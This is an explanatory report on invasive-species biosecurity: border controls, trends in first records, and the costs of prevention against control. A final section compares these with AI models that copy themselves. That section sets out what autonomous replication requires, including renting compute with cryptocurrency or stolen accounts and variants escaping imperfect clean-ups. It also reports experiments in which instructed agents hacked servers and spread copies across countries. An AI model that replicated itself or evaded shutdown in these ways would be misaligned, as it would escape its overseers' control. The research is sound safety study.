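FreshPlaza's *Australia farmers call for stronger biosecurity measures* describes a review which found that state governments, unlike the national government, had no long-term, predictable biosecurity budgets. This uncertainty is especially damaging because states do most of the work on the ground after a pest arrives, when speed matters most.

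Parliament has widened the department's powers. In 2022, with foot-and-mouth disease spreading in Indonesia, it considered a bill that raised penalties and let the agriculture minister set entry requirements quickly, as Maclean explains in *Biosecurity Amendment (Strengthening Biosecurity) Bill 2022*. The bill passed that year. Another amendment, which became law on 15 September 2026, was introduced to make travellers provide biosecurity information at set times, for example through a digital declaration. DAFF's *Making travel to Australia easier* says that completing the form before departure prompts people to leave risky items at home. The department could test this by comparing how often officers find undeclared goods on passengers who used the digital form and on those who used paper.

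### What a continental country could copy

New Zealand and Australia succeed partly because they have no land borders. Goods and passengers arrive through a limited number of ports and airports, where officers can wait for them. Drivers, by contrast, regularly bring restricted farm goods into the United States from Canada.

But isolation alone does not keep alien species out. Hawaii is about as remote as New Zealand, and has 105 established alien aphid species to New Zealand's 110. Over the long run, new ones established at almost the same rate in both places, about 0.8 a year. New Caledonia gained only 0.2 a year, and a study of its aphids attributes this mainly to its being away from major trade routes until recently. Trade seems to matter at least as much as isolation. Hawaii also receives much of its cargo from the American mainland, which has many pests that Hawaii lacks.

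Some pests and diseases also cross the sea without human help. Myrtle rust, a fungus that attacks eucalypts and related trees, reached Australia in 2010 and New Zealand in 2017, probably on the wind. Migratory birds can carry H5 bird flu, and the Freight & Trade Alliance's *DAFF – FTA/APSA Biosecurity Report 31* (2026) reports further detections in Australia in August 2026. A country depends on its neighbours for protection against such arrivals, so Australia surveys for pests in Papua New Guinea and Timor-Leste as well as along its own northern coast.

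A continental country could still adopt many of the other measures, because they don't depend on a coastline. It could require import standards before new goods enter, approve treatment companies abroad, re-check a sample of goods and travellers after clearance, and agree before an emergency how to share the costs. An independent inspector who publishes findings would also cost little, though Australia's experience suggests that the law should require the department to answer each recommendation by a deadline.

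Inspections at internal borders can partly replace the protection that the sea gives an island. California inspects vehicles at stations on its main roads, and Western Australia checks travellers from the eastern states for fruit and other risk goods. These checks work best where a desert or mountain range leaves few roads to watch. On central Europe's open borders they would be expensive and easy to avoid, and countries there would probably gain more from jointly raising standards at the ports where goods first enter.

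## Why do first records of alien species keep rising?

The worldwide count of alien species keeps rising, even though flushing ballast tanks cut the number of new species found in the Great Lakes and fewer new diseases reached New Zealand's crops. The most likely reasons are that trade has grown faster than protection, new trading partners supply species nobody had moved before, and most countries control few pathways. Scientists also search harder than they used to, which explains part of the rise. The global count is poor evidence of whether any single measure works, because it combines every pathway and its most reliable part ends in 2000.

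### Five centuries of first records

A first record is the year someone first reported an alien species in a country or region, so a species reported in ten countries has ten first records. *No saturation in the accumulation of alien species worldwide* (Seebens, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) compiled 45,813 first records for 16,926 established species in 282 countries, islands and other regions. Where a source gave only a period of up to 20 years, Seebens and colleagues picked a year within it at random.

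The database has fewer than eight first records a year on average between 1500 and 1800. The rate rose from 1800 onwards, slowing only during the two world wars, and reached 585 in 1996. The years 1970 to 2014 make up less than a tenth of the period but contain 37% of the records. The trend differed between groups of species.

| Group | First records a year, up to 2000 | Explanation that Seebens and colleagues suggest |
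|---|---|---|
| Insects, crustaceans, molluscs, algae | Rising steeply since about 1950 | More trade carries more stowaways and contaminants |
| Birds and reptiles | Rising steeply since about 1950 | Trade in pets |
| Vascular plants | Rose steeply in the nineteenth century, high since | Settlers and botanic gardens, then trade and gardening |
| Mammals | Falling since about 1950 | Fewer releases of game, fewer escapes from farms |
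| Fishes | Falling since about 1950, but rising in Europe | Partly as for mammals; in Europe, arrivals through the Suez Canal |

*Biological invasions: a global assessment of geographic distributions, long-term trends, and data gaps* (Seebens, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) merges seven databases covering 37,591 established species in 264 regions. It reports that the rate of new records has kept rising in nearly all regions and in every group except mammals. *A global dataset of native and alien distributions of alien species* (Gómez-Suárez, Laeseke and Seebens, 2025) then raised the total to 39,700 species. The apparent doubling between 2017 and 2025 reflects a change in what was counted, because the 2017 total included only species with a dated first record, while the later totals also draw on undated checklists.

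In the 2023 IPBES assessment, Roy and colleagues put the current rate at about 200 new alien species a year. That is far below the 585 first records in 1996, presumably because the IPBES figure counts each species once, however many countries it reaches.

### The projection to 2050

Seebens, Bacher and colleagues (2021), in *Projecting the continental accumulation of alien species through to 2050*, estimated how many more species will arrive if past trends continue. They fitted several versions of a model to records up to 1950, checked which one best predicted the records from 1950 to 2005, and ran that version forward. It predicts 36% more established alien species per continent in 2050 than in 2005, with the largest increase in Europe, about 2,500 species. Only in Australasia does it predict that new species will arrive more slowly, though the total there still grows.

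Roy and colleagues expect the real increase to be larger, because the activities that spread species are intensifying, but stricter rules could make it smaller. The check against records up to 2005 shows that the model can extend an old trend, but not how the trend would respond to controls that most countries had not yet adopted.

### Trade and the effort to keep up with it

For insects, crustaceans, molluscs and algae, the number of first records closely follows the value of a country's imports, with correlations above 0.71. This is weaker evidence that trade drives the rise than it seems, since any two things that grew during the twentieth century will correlate. The dips in first records during the world wars are better evidence, because trade collapsed and then recovered, but fieldwork also stopped in wartime, which could also explain the dips.

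If arrivals grew in proportion to trade, which rose nearly tenfold over the past fifty years, controls that stopped 80% of them would still let in about twice as many as at the start. Controls would have had to stop about 90% to hold the number level, and few of the measures that researchers have tested come close to that.

But the link between trade and invasions can weaken. Seebens and colleagues found in 2017 that, for insects, molluscs and algae, each extra dollar of imports brought fewer new species once imports were large. Better controls could explain this pattern, but so could the early arrival of the most easily carried species.

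### Species that had never invaded anywhere

If the same trade routes kept drawing on the same species, they should eventually run out of new ones to introduce. Seebens, Blackburn and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Global rise in emerging alien species results from increased accessibility* by looking for species that had never been recorded as alien anywhere before. These made up a quarter of first records from 2000 to 2005. The share was about half for molluscs, a third for crustaceans and plants, a quarter for insects, fishes and mammals, and one in 16 for birds.

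Seebens and colleagues then modelled invasions as random draws from a pool of species able to travel and settle. If the pool stayed the same size, the share of first records involving species never before recorded as alien should have fallen quickly in the twentieth century, when first records rose sharply. Instead, it fell slowly. The model could reproduce this only if the pool grew, which they attribute to trade with new regions and to environmental change. They estimate that 1% to 16% of all species on Earth, depending on the group, could become alien somewhere. About 65% of the birds in the pool had already done so, compared with 24% of the insects.

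The size of the pool is inferred, since nobody can list the species in it. The model would also count a newly described snail as a new candidate, even if traders had been moving it unnoticed for a century. Still, expanding trade is a good explanation for why the supply of new species has not run out. This matters for policy because about a quarter of first records were of species not previously recorded as alien anywhere, which no list of known invaders could have included. The rest were already alien somewhere else, so screening and horizon scanning could in principle have flagged them.

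### Are people just looking harder?

Better searching probably accounts for some of the increase. After 1950, first records rose most steeply in groups that are mostly small and easy to overlook, while first records of mammals, which people notice quickly, declined. The countries with the most recorded alien species are also those that scientists have studied most. Records can also fall because scientists search too little, even if new species keep arriving. New records of alien fungi that attack African plants have declined since the 1980s, and the 2025 update attributes this to a lack of research.

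In 2018 Seebens and colleagues adjusted the first records for changes in search effort to test how much those changes mattered. The adjustment raised the numbers before 1900 and lowered those afterwards, so the increase began earlier and was less steep, but the general pattern stayed the same. Plants also suggest that searching doesn't explain the whole increase, because botanists had recorded them carefully for centuries, yet new alien plants continued to appear at a high rate.

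Spread between neighbouring countries may also distort the trend, because a species introduced once and then found in ten countries adds ten first records. When Seebens and colleagues kept only the first record on each continent, which left 56% of the data, the trends were similar but less clear.

### Two kinds of delay

A species may live in a country for years before anyone finds it, and the finder may take years to publish. Because of the delay before discovery, this year's first records reflect the trade and border controls of earlier decades. The delay before publication makes the counts for the most recent years too low. The 2017 analysis therefore stopped at 2000, although its database continued to 2014. The raw figures fall after 2000, which could be mistaken for a decline in invasions.

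Neither delay can explain the long rise, but the delay before discovery can hide the effect of a successful policy. Suppose that 100 species a year establish in a region and that each undiscovered species has a 1 in 20 chance of being found in any year. Eventually, biologists find 100 a year. If a new policy then halves the number that establish, they will still find about 80 a year after one decade and about 68 after two, because many of the species they find will have arrived before the policy.

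The global curve also can't be used to judge most international measures, including the rules on wood packaging and ballast water, because it ends in 2000 and the rise up to then happened mostly without them.

### Few countries control many pathways

The number of national laws and international agreements on alien species has grown over the past century, but most countries still have no law aimed specifically at these species. In 2017 Seebens and colleagues noted that most of the comprehensive national systems, including those of the United States, Japan and the European Union, relied on lists of unwanted species, which miss any that nobody has identified. Pyšek and colleagues conclude that scientists have identified ways to reduce invasions but governments often fail to carry them out.

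Seebens and colleagues present New Zealand as the exception to this rise. First records of alien plants there dropped in the 1990s, which they link to the Biosecurity Act 1993 and its reliance on permitted species, but the timing makes this doubtful. Garden plants often take decades to escape, so most of the plants that botanists found in the wild in the 1990s had probably entered the country long before the act. The act should have reduced first records much later.

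### How a measure can work while the total rises

Suppose that 10 new species a year reach a country in ballast water and 20 by other routes. Over the next twenty years, traffic doubles on every route, and a ballast rule stops 80% of the species that would have arrived in ballast water. The country then receives 4 species a year in ballast water and 40 by other routes. The rule has kept the total at 44 instead of 60, but a critic could call it a failure because the total was 30 twenty years earlier.

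Nobody can observe the 60, so researchers have to estimate it. The best way would be to compare countries that adopted the same rule at different times, using records from decades before and after. Researchers would need to count only species likely to have used the regulated route, and to allow for changes in traffic and search effort. Species that reach the same country by other routes would be a useful check. If first records of ballast species fell while those of garden escapes kept rising, a general decline in searching would be unlikely to explain the fall.

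The global database isn't enough for such a comparison, because a first record gives only a species, a place and a year. Researchers have to work out the pathway separately, and for many species, especially microbes, there is no evidence of how they arrived.

### Has policy failed?

The argument that prevention has failed rests on its results. Governments agreed to manage pathways by 2020, but Roy and colleagues found only partial progress. Canavan and colleagues note that new establishments continue to increase worldwide despite more biosecurity. The damage also depends on the species that actually arrive, so a lake full of alien mussels is still damaged even if there might have been more without prevention.

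Controls may still have slowed the rise. Seebens and colleagues, who documented it, think the numbers "would have probably been much worse" without controls. They cite a fall in new alien insects with certain feeding habits in the United States, probably because of the Plant Quarantine Act of 1912. Stricter rules also seem to have helped reduce the number of new alien mammals. But the drop in mammals is weak evidence for this, because the societies that used to release them lost public support during the twentieth century, and relatively few mammal species are left to introduce.

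The second case is convincing for particular pathways but unproven for the world as a whole. Governments have failed to reduce the total, but that is mainly a reason to keep the controls that work and extend controls to neglected routes and countries. In an article published by Stellenbosch University, Seebens similarly argues that strict, rigorously enforced rules could stem the flow of new species, and that Europe has a lot of room for improvement because its rules are comparatively lax.

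### Halving the rate by 2030

Target 6 of the 2022 global biodiversity framework asks governments to keep out the invasive species they consider priorities, and to cut the arrival and establishment of other invaders by at least half by 2030. Anne Larigauderie, then executive secretary of IPBES, called the commitment "vital, but also very ambitious", according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Invasive alien species pose global threats to nature, economies, human health*.

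The framework's main indicator is the rate at which invasive alien species establish, generally with 2011–2020 as the reference period where data exist. This is narrower than the count of first records, which includes species that do no known harm. Governments have no comparable global measure of introductions, because hardly anyone records the arrivals that die out. More than half of the alien species that IPBES lists as invasive are invertebrates, which mostly arrive by accident.

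The two delays will distort the result in opposite directions. Invaders that settled before 2022 will continue to turn up, which could hide a real improvement. Records from the last few years before 2030 that are still unpublished could make the rate appear to have fallen when it had not. Small countries also find so few invaders that chance can hide a real change. If a country normally finds ten new invaders every five years and truly halves the rate, it will still find more than five about 38% of the time.

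There is no sign yet that the world is on course to meet the target. The latest global data show rates still rising, although they mostly reflect arrivals from before governments adopted it. Governments are due to review their collective progress at a conference in Armenia in October 2026, far too soon for first records to show an effect. Random checks of arriving goods, luggage and ballast water would show sooner whether arrivals are falling, but not whether fewer species are becoming established. On a busy pathway, establishment may hardly change even if arrivals halve.

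## Is preventing invasions cheaper than controlling them?

Prevention is usually cheaper than control if one measure keeps out many species and a few of them would do great damage. It can cost more than control if a pest is unlikely to arrive or would be cheap to control after it arrived. Most of the evidence comes from models, and their results depend heavily on how many invasions the modellers assume a measure will stop. The best-known figure, that each dollar spent on prevention returns 100, comes from a policy document that cites no study for it.

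### Paying now to avoid a loss later

A government pays for prevention every year, whether or not a pest would have arrived. It pays for an invasion only if one happens, perhaps decades later, but then usually for as long as the pest stays. Economists compare the two by discounting, which converts future sums into today's money. At a discount rate of 5%, $105 next year is worth $100 now, and losing $10 million every year forever is equivalent to losing $200 million now.

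Let *h* be the chance that a pest establishes in any one year, *r* the discount rate, and *L* the value of all the damage that follows, as of the year the pest establishes. The expected loss in today's money is *L* × *h*/(*h* + *r*). Prevention lowers *h*, and its benefit is the resulting fall in expected loss.

Suppose a pest has a 10% chance of establishing each year and, once established, would do $10 million of damage a year for ever. A programme costing $2 million a year halves that chance, and the government stops paying for it if the pest establishes. At a 5% discount rate, the expected damage is $133 million without the programme and $100 million with it. The table shows how the result changes if one assumption changes. All the numbers are invented.

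| Case | Expected damage avoided | Expected cost of the programme | Worth paying for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $33 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Control would limit the loss to $4 million a year, including its own cost | $13 million | $20 million | No |
| The pest has a 1% chance of establishing each year, which the programme halves | $15 million | $36 million | No |
| Ten such 1% pests, with the programme halving the chance for each | $152 million | At most $40 million | Yes |
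| The discount rate is 10% | $17 million | $13 million | Yes, narrowly |

The two cases with unlikely pests show the economic argument for pathway rules. A programme against one unlikely pest loses money, but it is worthwhile if it also works against nine others at no extra cost.

The programme in this example only postpones the invasion, because a pest with a 5% chance of establishing each year will eventually do so. Ten years' delay still avoids $10 million of damage a year, which is worth $77 million today, or nearly 40% of the value of keeping the pest out for ever. It also gives researchers time to find a better treatment or a biological control agent.

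### Zebra mussels and garden plants

In 2002 the ecologist Brian Leung and colleagues published an early calculation that covered both prevention and control, for zebra mussels, which clog water pipes, in an American lake with a power plant. In each year of their model, the lake is either invaded or not. A planner chooses how much to spend on preventing invasion and how much on killing mussels already there, while the plant adjusts its labour and equipment. The researchers calculated the mix of spending that leaves society best off over time.

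The answer was that society could benefit from spending up to $324,000 a year to keep the mussel out of that one lake. In 2001, the US Fish and Wildlife Service spent $825,000 on all aquatic invaders in all American lakes. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because other bodies also spent money and most lakes have no power plant to protect. The $324,000 is also a ceiling on what prevention is worth, and gives little indication of whether boat checks at that price would work.

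In 2007, Reuben Keller, David Lodge and David Finnoff used a simpler model to study whether Australia's screening of imported plants pays, even though most rejected plants would have been harmless. The model compares the sales that the ornamental plant trade loses when assessors reject harmless species with the damage avoided by keeping weeds out. Because weeds are rarely eradicated, their damage recurs every year, so the study covered periods from 10 to 500 years.

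In the economic analysis, screening came out ahead across the range of assumptions considered reasonable, even with low figures for weed damage and high ones for the value of the plants. *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator*, a later Australian paper, cites what appears to be the same analysis for the claim that the system will save up to A$1.8 billion over 50 years. That figure is the top of a range, and it relies on tests that probably overstate the accuracy of screening. But the conclusion that screening is worthwhile is fairly robust, because the trade in any one ornamental plant is worth little compared with the damage a bad weed does over decades.

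### How long wood treatment takes to pay for itself

The most complete study of a pathway rule is *Pathway-level risk analysis* (Leung, Springborn and colleagues, 2014). It estimated the costs and benefits for the United States of ISPM 15, the standard for wood packaging, from 2004 to 2050.

The cost estimate starts from a survey of packaging manufacturers, who put treatment at about $1.50 per pallet. A model of world trade was then used to estimate how this would raise transport costs and change what Americans buy. The estimated loss was $437 million in the first year, when every pallet needed treatment. It was lower in later years because a pallet lasts about six years and only new ones need treating.

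The benefits took several steps to estimate:

1. Leung and colleagues estimated that about 6,800 species of wood borer could travel in packaging. In the century to 2008, 58 had established in the United States.
2. They sorted the species by how often inspectors had intercepted them, and worked out what chance of establishment per arrival would have produced the known number of invaders.
3. They assumed that arrivals grow in step with imports and that treatment cuts them by 52%.
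4. They put the average damage from a new borer at $34 million a year, starting ten years after it establishes. The figure counts only losses to the timber market and to homeowners. It averages many harmless species with a few very destructive ones.

On these assumptions, 314 borers would have established by 2050 without the rule, and treatment would prevent 105 of them. Yearly benefits exceed yearly costs by 2016, and total benefits match total costs in 2024, twenty years after the rule began. The net gain by 2050 is $11.9 billion in today's money, at a 3% discount rate. Leung said in the Ecological Society of America's *Slowing the insect invasion* that even a delay might spare the country the cost of another emerald ash borer for a generation.

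The headline figure is very uncertain. When Leung and colleagues varied all the uncertain quantities together in 10,000 simulations, the rule paid for itself in only 53% of them. The average gain was $9.2 billion but the median was $0.5 billion, because most of the average comes from a minority of runs in which treatment kept out very damaging pests. They compare the rule to insurance, which is fair, because a homeowner whose house never burns down also loses money on the policy.

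The assumption about trade matters even more. In an alternative version of the model, arrivals grow at a steady rate fitted to past discoveries instead of rising with imports. The rule then prevents only 22 invasions by 2050, loses $2.2 billion on average, and pays for itself in 11% of runs. The main version implies several new borers a year even with treatment, many more than researchers seem to have found lately. Treatment may work better than Leung and colleagues assumed, which would raise its value, or imports may bring in fewer new pests, which would lower it. Undetected arrivals could also explain part of the gap.

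The 52% figure is also the highest of Haack and colleagues' estimates, and their later estimate was 36%. In the worst simulations, the rule had a net loss of about $4.8 billion, presumably close to its full cost. If the benefits shrink in proportion to the lower estimate, the net gain by 2050 falls from $11.9 billion to just under $7 billion. Because exporters complied early, the true effect could also be larger than either estimate.

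### Where the ratio of 1 to 100 comes from

Governments often use the invasion curve, which plots the area a species occupies against time, to argue for prevention. The area stays small at first, then grows rapidly and levels off. *Invasive species and their impacts on agri-ecosystems* calls this the most frequently presented picture of the returns on managing invasions, and credits it to the government of Victoria, Australia.

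The ratios printed on the curve appear in the Victorian Government's *Invasive Plants and Animals Policy Framework* (2010). They are economic returns, in dollars of benefit for each dollar spent:

| Stage | Printed return |
|---|---|
| Prevention | 1:100 |
| Eradication | 1:25 |
| Containment | 1:5–10 |
| Protecting particular assets once the species is widespread | 1:1–5 |

The framework cites no study for these numbers, though it does cite a model of weeds in grain crops, in which the largest benefits came from acting against highly invasive weeds while they were still scarce. This supports the order of the stages but not how far apart their ratios are. The framework also says that eradication can be almost as cost-effective as prevention, which is hard to reconcile with the fourfold difference between their ratios. A later Victorian document, *Eastern Region Pest Animal Strategy 2020 2030*,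 reprints the same ratios with the label "indicative only", which anyone quoting them should keep.

The ratio compares the benefit of prevention with its cost. People also misread it as meaning that prevention costs a hundredth of what control costs. On the same curve, a dollar spent on prevention returns 20 to 100 times as much as a dollar spent protecting assets from a widespread species.

The curve's order has exceptions too. The framework cites an estimate that Australia's biological control of weeds has returned about $23 for every dollar since 1903, although most of the target weeds were already widespread. Evidence in the Parliament of Australia's *Cost of responding to invasive species* (2004) shows that the ranking also depends on which benefits are counted. A million dollars spent on eradicating new weed outbreaks secured an estimated 83 native species, compared with 16 for biological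 control of major weeds. But eradication returned 1.4 times its cost in economic side benefits, while biological control returned ten times its cost.

Early eradication can also compete with prevention if officials are lucky. In March 1999, divers found the black-striped mussel, a relative of the zebra mussel, in a Darwin marina where a survey had found none six months earlier. Officials closed three marinas, tracked down vessels that had left, and poured chlorine and copper sulphate into the water. The materials cost more than A$2 million, and the mussel threatened a local pearl industry worth A$40 million a year. Officials reopened the marinas within a month, and monitoring found no more mussels. This success depended on lock gates, which let officials poison the marinas without treating the open sea.

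Australia's fire ant programme shows how forecasts of this kind can mislead. In 2001 government economists estimated that the ants would cost A$8.9 billion over 30 years if nobody controlled them, and that a five-year eradication programme costing A$124 million would return 25 to 1. The Victorian curve later gave the same ratio for eradication in general, though this could be coincidence. The economists' ratio assumed that eradication would succeed, but the ants are still spreading, and governments have committed nearly five times the original budget for just the four years to 2027. The money may still have been well spent, because the ants would probably have spread much further without it.

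### How little recorded spending goes to prevention

The InvaCost database collects published costs of invasions from around the world. Cuthbert, Diagne and colleagues (2022) used it in *Biological invasion costs reveal insufficient proactive management worldwide* to compare spending before and after invasions between 1960 and 2020. They included only costs that were actually incurred and came from reliable sources, and expressed them in 2017 US dollars.

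| Type of cost | Recorded total, 1960–2020 |
|---|---|
| Damage | $1,130.6 billion |
| Management after invasion | $72.7 billion |
| Research, education and administration | $15.6 billion |
| Management before invasion | $2.8 billion |
| Mixed management | $4.2 billion |

Spending before invasion was about 3% of all management spending, and only 24 countries had recorded any. When forecasts and less reliable figures are added back, spending after invasion is still about 18 times higher than spending before it, but total damage rises to $5.1 trillion, more than four times the total without them.

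The $2.8 billion that InvaCost records for prevention worldwide over six decades is almost certainly far too low. Dodd's estimate implies that Australia's biosecurity system alone costs about A$10.5 billion over 50 years, though that includes some work after the border. The first year of ISPM 15 cost the American economy about a sixth of the InvaCost total. Border agencies rarely publish their budgets as spending on alien species, and the database mostly leaves out what exporters and shipowners pay. Individual entries can also distort the totals. Vertebrates appear to receive most of the prevention money mainly because of one programme that monitored invasive fish in Mexico.

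Even an accurate figure would not prove that governments spend too little on prevention. Control has to deal with every invader that has accumulated over centuries, while prevention deals only with new ones, and effective prevention may be cheap. Cuthbert and colleagues acknowledge this last possibility but think it cannot be the whole explanation, because damage has grown faster than management spending and governments begin managing a species about 11 years after the first report of its damage.

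They also estimated that each dollar of management avoided $53.50 of damage, and that the 11-year delay had cost the world about $1.2 trillion. These figures come from curves fitted to worldwide yearly totals, in a model that assumes management reduces damage, so they cannot be used to test whether it does. In a separate analysis of countries, those that spent more on prevention did not report significantly lower damage. That is weak evidence against prevention, because countries that record one kind of cost carefully tend to record the others too.

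In 2025 Ismael Soto and colleagues used species' ranges and economic data to estimate costs in countries that had reported none. They put the cost of 162 invasive species at more than $2.2 trillion since 1960, with about 70% of it in Europe. This probably gives a better picture of where the damage falls than the raw records, which come disproportionately from North America. However, the estimate depends on the assumption that a species does similar harm in countries where nobody has studied it, which can be badly wrong. The sea walnut, for example, devastated the Black Sea but not the Baltic.

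### What the comparisons leave out

Many estimates concern species already known to be destructive. Cuthbert and colleagues give the example of a fire ant nest near Auckland airport, which New Zealand destroyed in 2001 for about NZ$1.4 million. Officials had forecast damage of at least NZ$318 million a year if the ants spread. Cuthbert and colleagues describe this as investment before invasion, but the ants had already nested, so it was a quick eradication. The example is also a success chosen because the species was so dangerous.

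Prevention has to work before anyone knows which species are dangerous. Suppose a treatment costs $1 million for each species it excludes, and excluding a harmful species avoids $100 million of damage. If only one species in 20 would have been harmful, the return is 5 to 1, not 100 to 1. Leung and colleagues accounted for this by including harmless borers in their average.

Studies also often leave out what a rule costs traders and their customers, although Keller's group and Leung's both counted these costs. Cuthbert and colleagues note that reported costs often omit the value of other uses of the same money, and sometimes even the cost of labour.

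Estimates can also be too low, because many kinds of harm have no price. The fire ant forecast excluded damage to nature and to people's way of life. If Florida spent its 2025–26 python removal budget of $2 million every year forever, the total would be worth about $67 million today at a 3% discount rate. That figure covers only the hunting and excludes the loss of the mammals that have vanished from the Everglades.

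### Why a manager might still choose control

In 2007 David Finnoff, Jason Shogren, Brian Leung and David Lodge offered an explanation for why reasonable managers might spend little on prevention. Prevention lowers the chance of a loss but may fail completely, whereas control acts on a pest that is known to be present. In their model, a manager who dislikes risk therefore spends less on prevention and more on control.

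Suppose a manager can afford only one of two options for the next decade. Better inspections would cut the chance of an invasion from 60% to 40%, and an invasion would cost $20 million. A control team would leave the chance at 60% but limit the damage to $14 million. Expected damage is slightly lower with inspections, at $8 million compared with $8.4 million for the control team. But inspections leave a 40% chance of losing $20 million, while the control team limits the loss to $14 million. A manager who would struggle to survive the larger loss could reasonably choose the team.

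This reasoning suits the manager of one park or reservoir better than a national government. A government faces hundreds of possible pests, so good and bad outcomes partly cancel out, and it can usually choose the option with the lower average cost. Where local managers decide, a national emergency fund that covers the worst losses would make prevention a safer choice for them.

Politics, like caution, pushes governments toward control rather than prevention. People harmed by an established pest can lobby for money to control it, but nobody can identify the farms that prevention protected. Cuthbert and colleagues observe that when prevention succeeds, there is no visible damage to justify its funding. The costs of an invasion may also fall on another region or industry, or on a later government. The Victorian Government, whose invasion curve made the case for prevention famous, acknowledges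 that its own work on waterways has focused mainly on established species.

Agencies' budgets may also be too small to achieve the risk reductions they announce, as Davidson, Hewitt and Kashian (2015) concluded in *Understanding Acceptable Level of Risk*, a review of how agencies set those levels. An agency could show the gap by publishing, for each pathway, what it spends and what share of arriving goods still carries pests after inspection. A minister could then weigh the cost against measured results, rather than only against an absence of disasters.

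## What would a focus on pathways mean for AI that can copy itself?

Researchers have shown that some AI models can copy themselves to other computers when told to. If such copies formed a population that kept itself going without human help, it would probably be much harder to remove than to prevent, as with invasive species. Nobody had publicly reported such a population by early October 2026. Of the measures governments use against alien species, safeguards at the source carry over best to AI. Measures that depend on a border, or that assume an organism cannot change its behaviour to get past a check, carry over badly.

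### What a copy needs

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large file of numbers that powerful chips use to work out each answer. An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it act on computers over many steps. In autonomous replication, an agent copies itself to other machines and keeps the copies running without human help. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides the task into four abilities: earning money, acquiring computing power, installing and maintaining copies, and adapting to obstacles.

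A copy can carry the model's weights, or it can use somebody else's model over the internet through a paid or stolen account. Carrying the weights makes the copy independent but requires a machine with enough memory to run them. A copy that relies on an account needs little hardware, but it stops working when the company that runs the model closes the account.

Either way, somebody has to pay for the computing, unless the agent steals it. An agent has no legal identity and would struggle to open a bank account, so *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) assumes that it would earn cryptocurrency and spend it with companies that accept it. Renting a server this way doesn't require AI. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes a program that copies itself onto commercial servers it rents with Bitcoin. Continuing to run is harder, since each copy has to keep covering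 its costs.

A self-copying agent that survives only while somebody keeps launching it resembles a casual alien species, which needs new arrivals to persist. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, count a population as growing only if it adds agents faster than it loses them to shutdowns, detection and exhausted budgets. By that standard, an agent that has copied itself once has arrived but has not established a population.

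### Breeders, ecosystems and escape from control

*Evolvable AI*, a paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published in PNAS in April 2026, gives the fullest comparison of AI with living organisms. It distinguishes two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide which AI systems reproduce and which traits to favour, as farmers do with cattle. In an "ecosystem" scenario, systems reproduce in the open, and the variants that persist and spread best become more common.

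They also argue that any imperfect control over reproduction favours the variants that escape it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose 1,000 copies are running and ten have a change that helps them survive a clean-up. The clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies and half of the altered ones, leaving about ten ordinary copies and five altered ones. If the survivors multiply back to 1,000 and pass on their traits, about a third of the copies are now altered. After another such clean-up and recovery, about 96% are altered. Müller and colleagues conclude that human control over AI reproduction must be central, absolute and complete, according to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

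The example works only if copies differ and pass on their differences. Living things vary naturally, but a copied file is normally identical to the original. In a letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose checking a system for five properties that together make evolution possible: the system can create copies; the copies inherit prompts, memories or tools; something changes what they inherit; something favours some variants over others; and the system can reach the outside world. However, an agent may be able to get round a control without evolving because, unlike a beetle in a kiln, it can try another approach when it meets an obstacle.

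Others have used similar comparisons more loosely. *PropensityBench* (2025) bases its categories of "self-proliferation" on the behaviour of living things, including cuckoos that lay their eggs in other birds' nests. *Modelling the Threat from AI* warns that machines that reproduce and seek energy could be "invasive" well before any AI becomes superintelligent and far outperforms people. TechRadar's headline was *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, though the research centre's announcement of the PNAS paper does not use the phrase.

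The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the danger is further off. His essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, also published in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), argues that AI is still domesticated because developers keep obedient systems and retrain or discard the rest. He also counts the thousands of users who adapt a model to their own tastes as breeders, like the thousands of people who bred dogs. Müller and colleagues object that farmers select for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect their control over the animal, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which might. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any person without becoming harder to control. That is weak evidence, since a chess program can only choose chess moves. His argument that selling a model to people who want it is still breeding, even if some of them have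 bad intentions, is more convincing.

Both sides agree that AI reproducing without supervision would be dangerous, and Boudry thinks self-replicating agents should probably be banned. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues say that governments should act before the threat is obviously imminent. They cite an experiment in which models copied themselves by breaking into other machines, and they call this copying unauthorised. But the researchers had told the models to do it, so the experiment is evidence that models can copy themselves this way, not that they are inclined to.

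### What tests of copying have found

That experiment, by the research organisation Palisade, is the most complete test so far. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working AI model there. Models with published weights, such as the Qwen models, copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models cannot access theirs, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

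| Model | Released | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, published weights | | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, published weights | | 33% |

These rates leave out the runs in which a model refused the task. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 15% of runs and the larger Qwen model in 7%. Developers have since released stronger models.

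Air and colleagues then gave the smaller Qwen model one instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and successive copies spread to Finland and then India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers stopped it. But every target was easy to break into, with a single flaw and no defences, and the researchers had supplied machines with suitable chips. In a separate series with the larger Qwen model, copies also succeeded less often further along the chain, producing a new copy in 9% of attempts at the second step and 6% at the third. At 6%, a copy needs about 17 attempts on average to replace itself, so a population would shrink unless copies usually lasted long enough to make that many.

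Earlier tests examined parts of the process. RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests, covered obtaining resources and model weights, installing the weights elsewhere and keeping the copy running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Researchers scored each task separately, so the results are only weak evidence of whether a model could do them all in sequence. In another 2025 study, an older Qwen model copied itself in 70% of attempts when researchers gave it access to the target machine.

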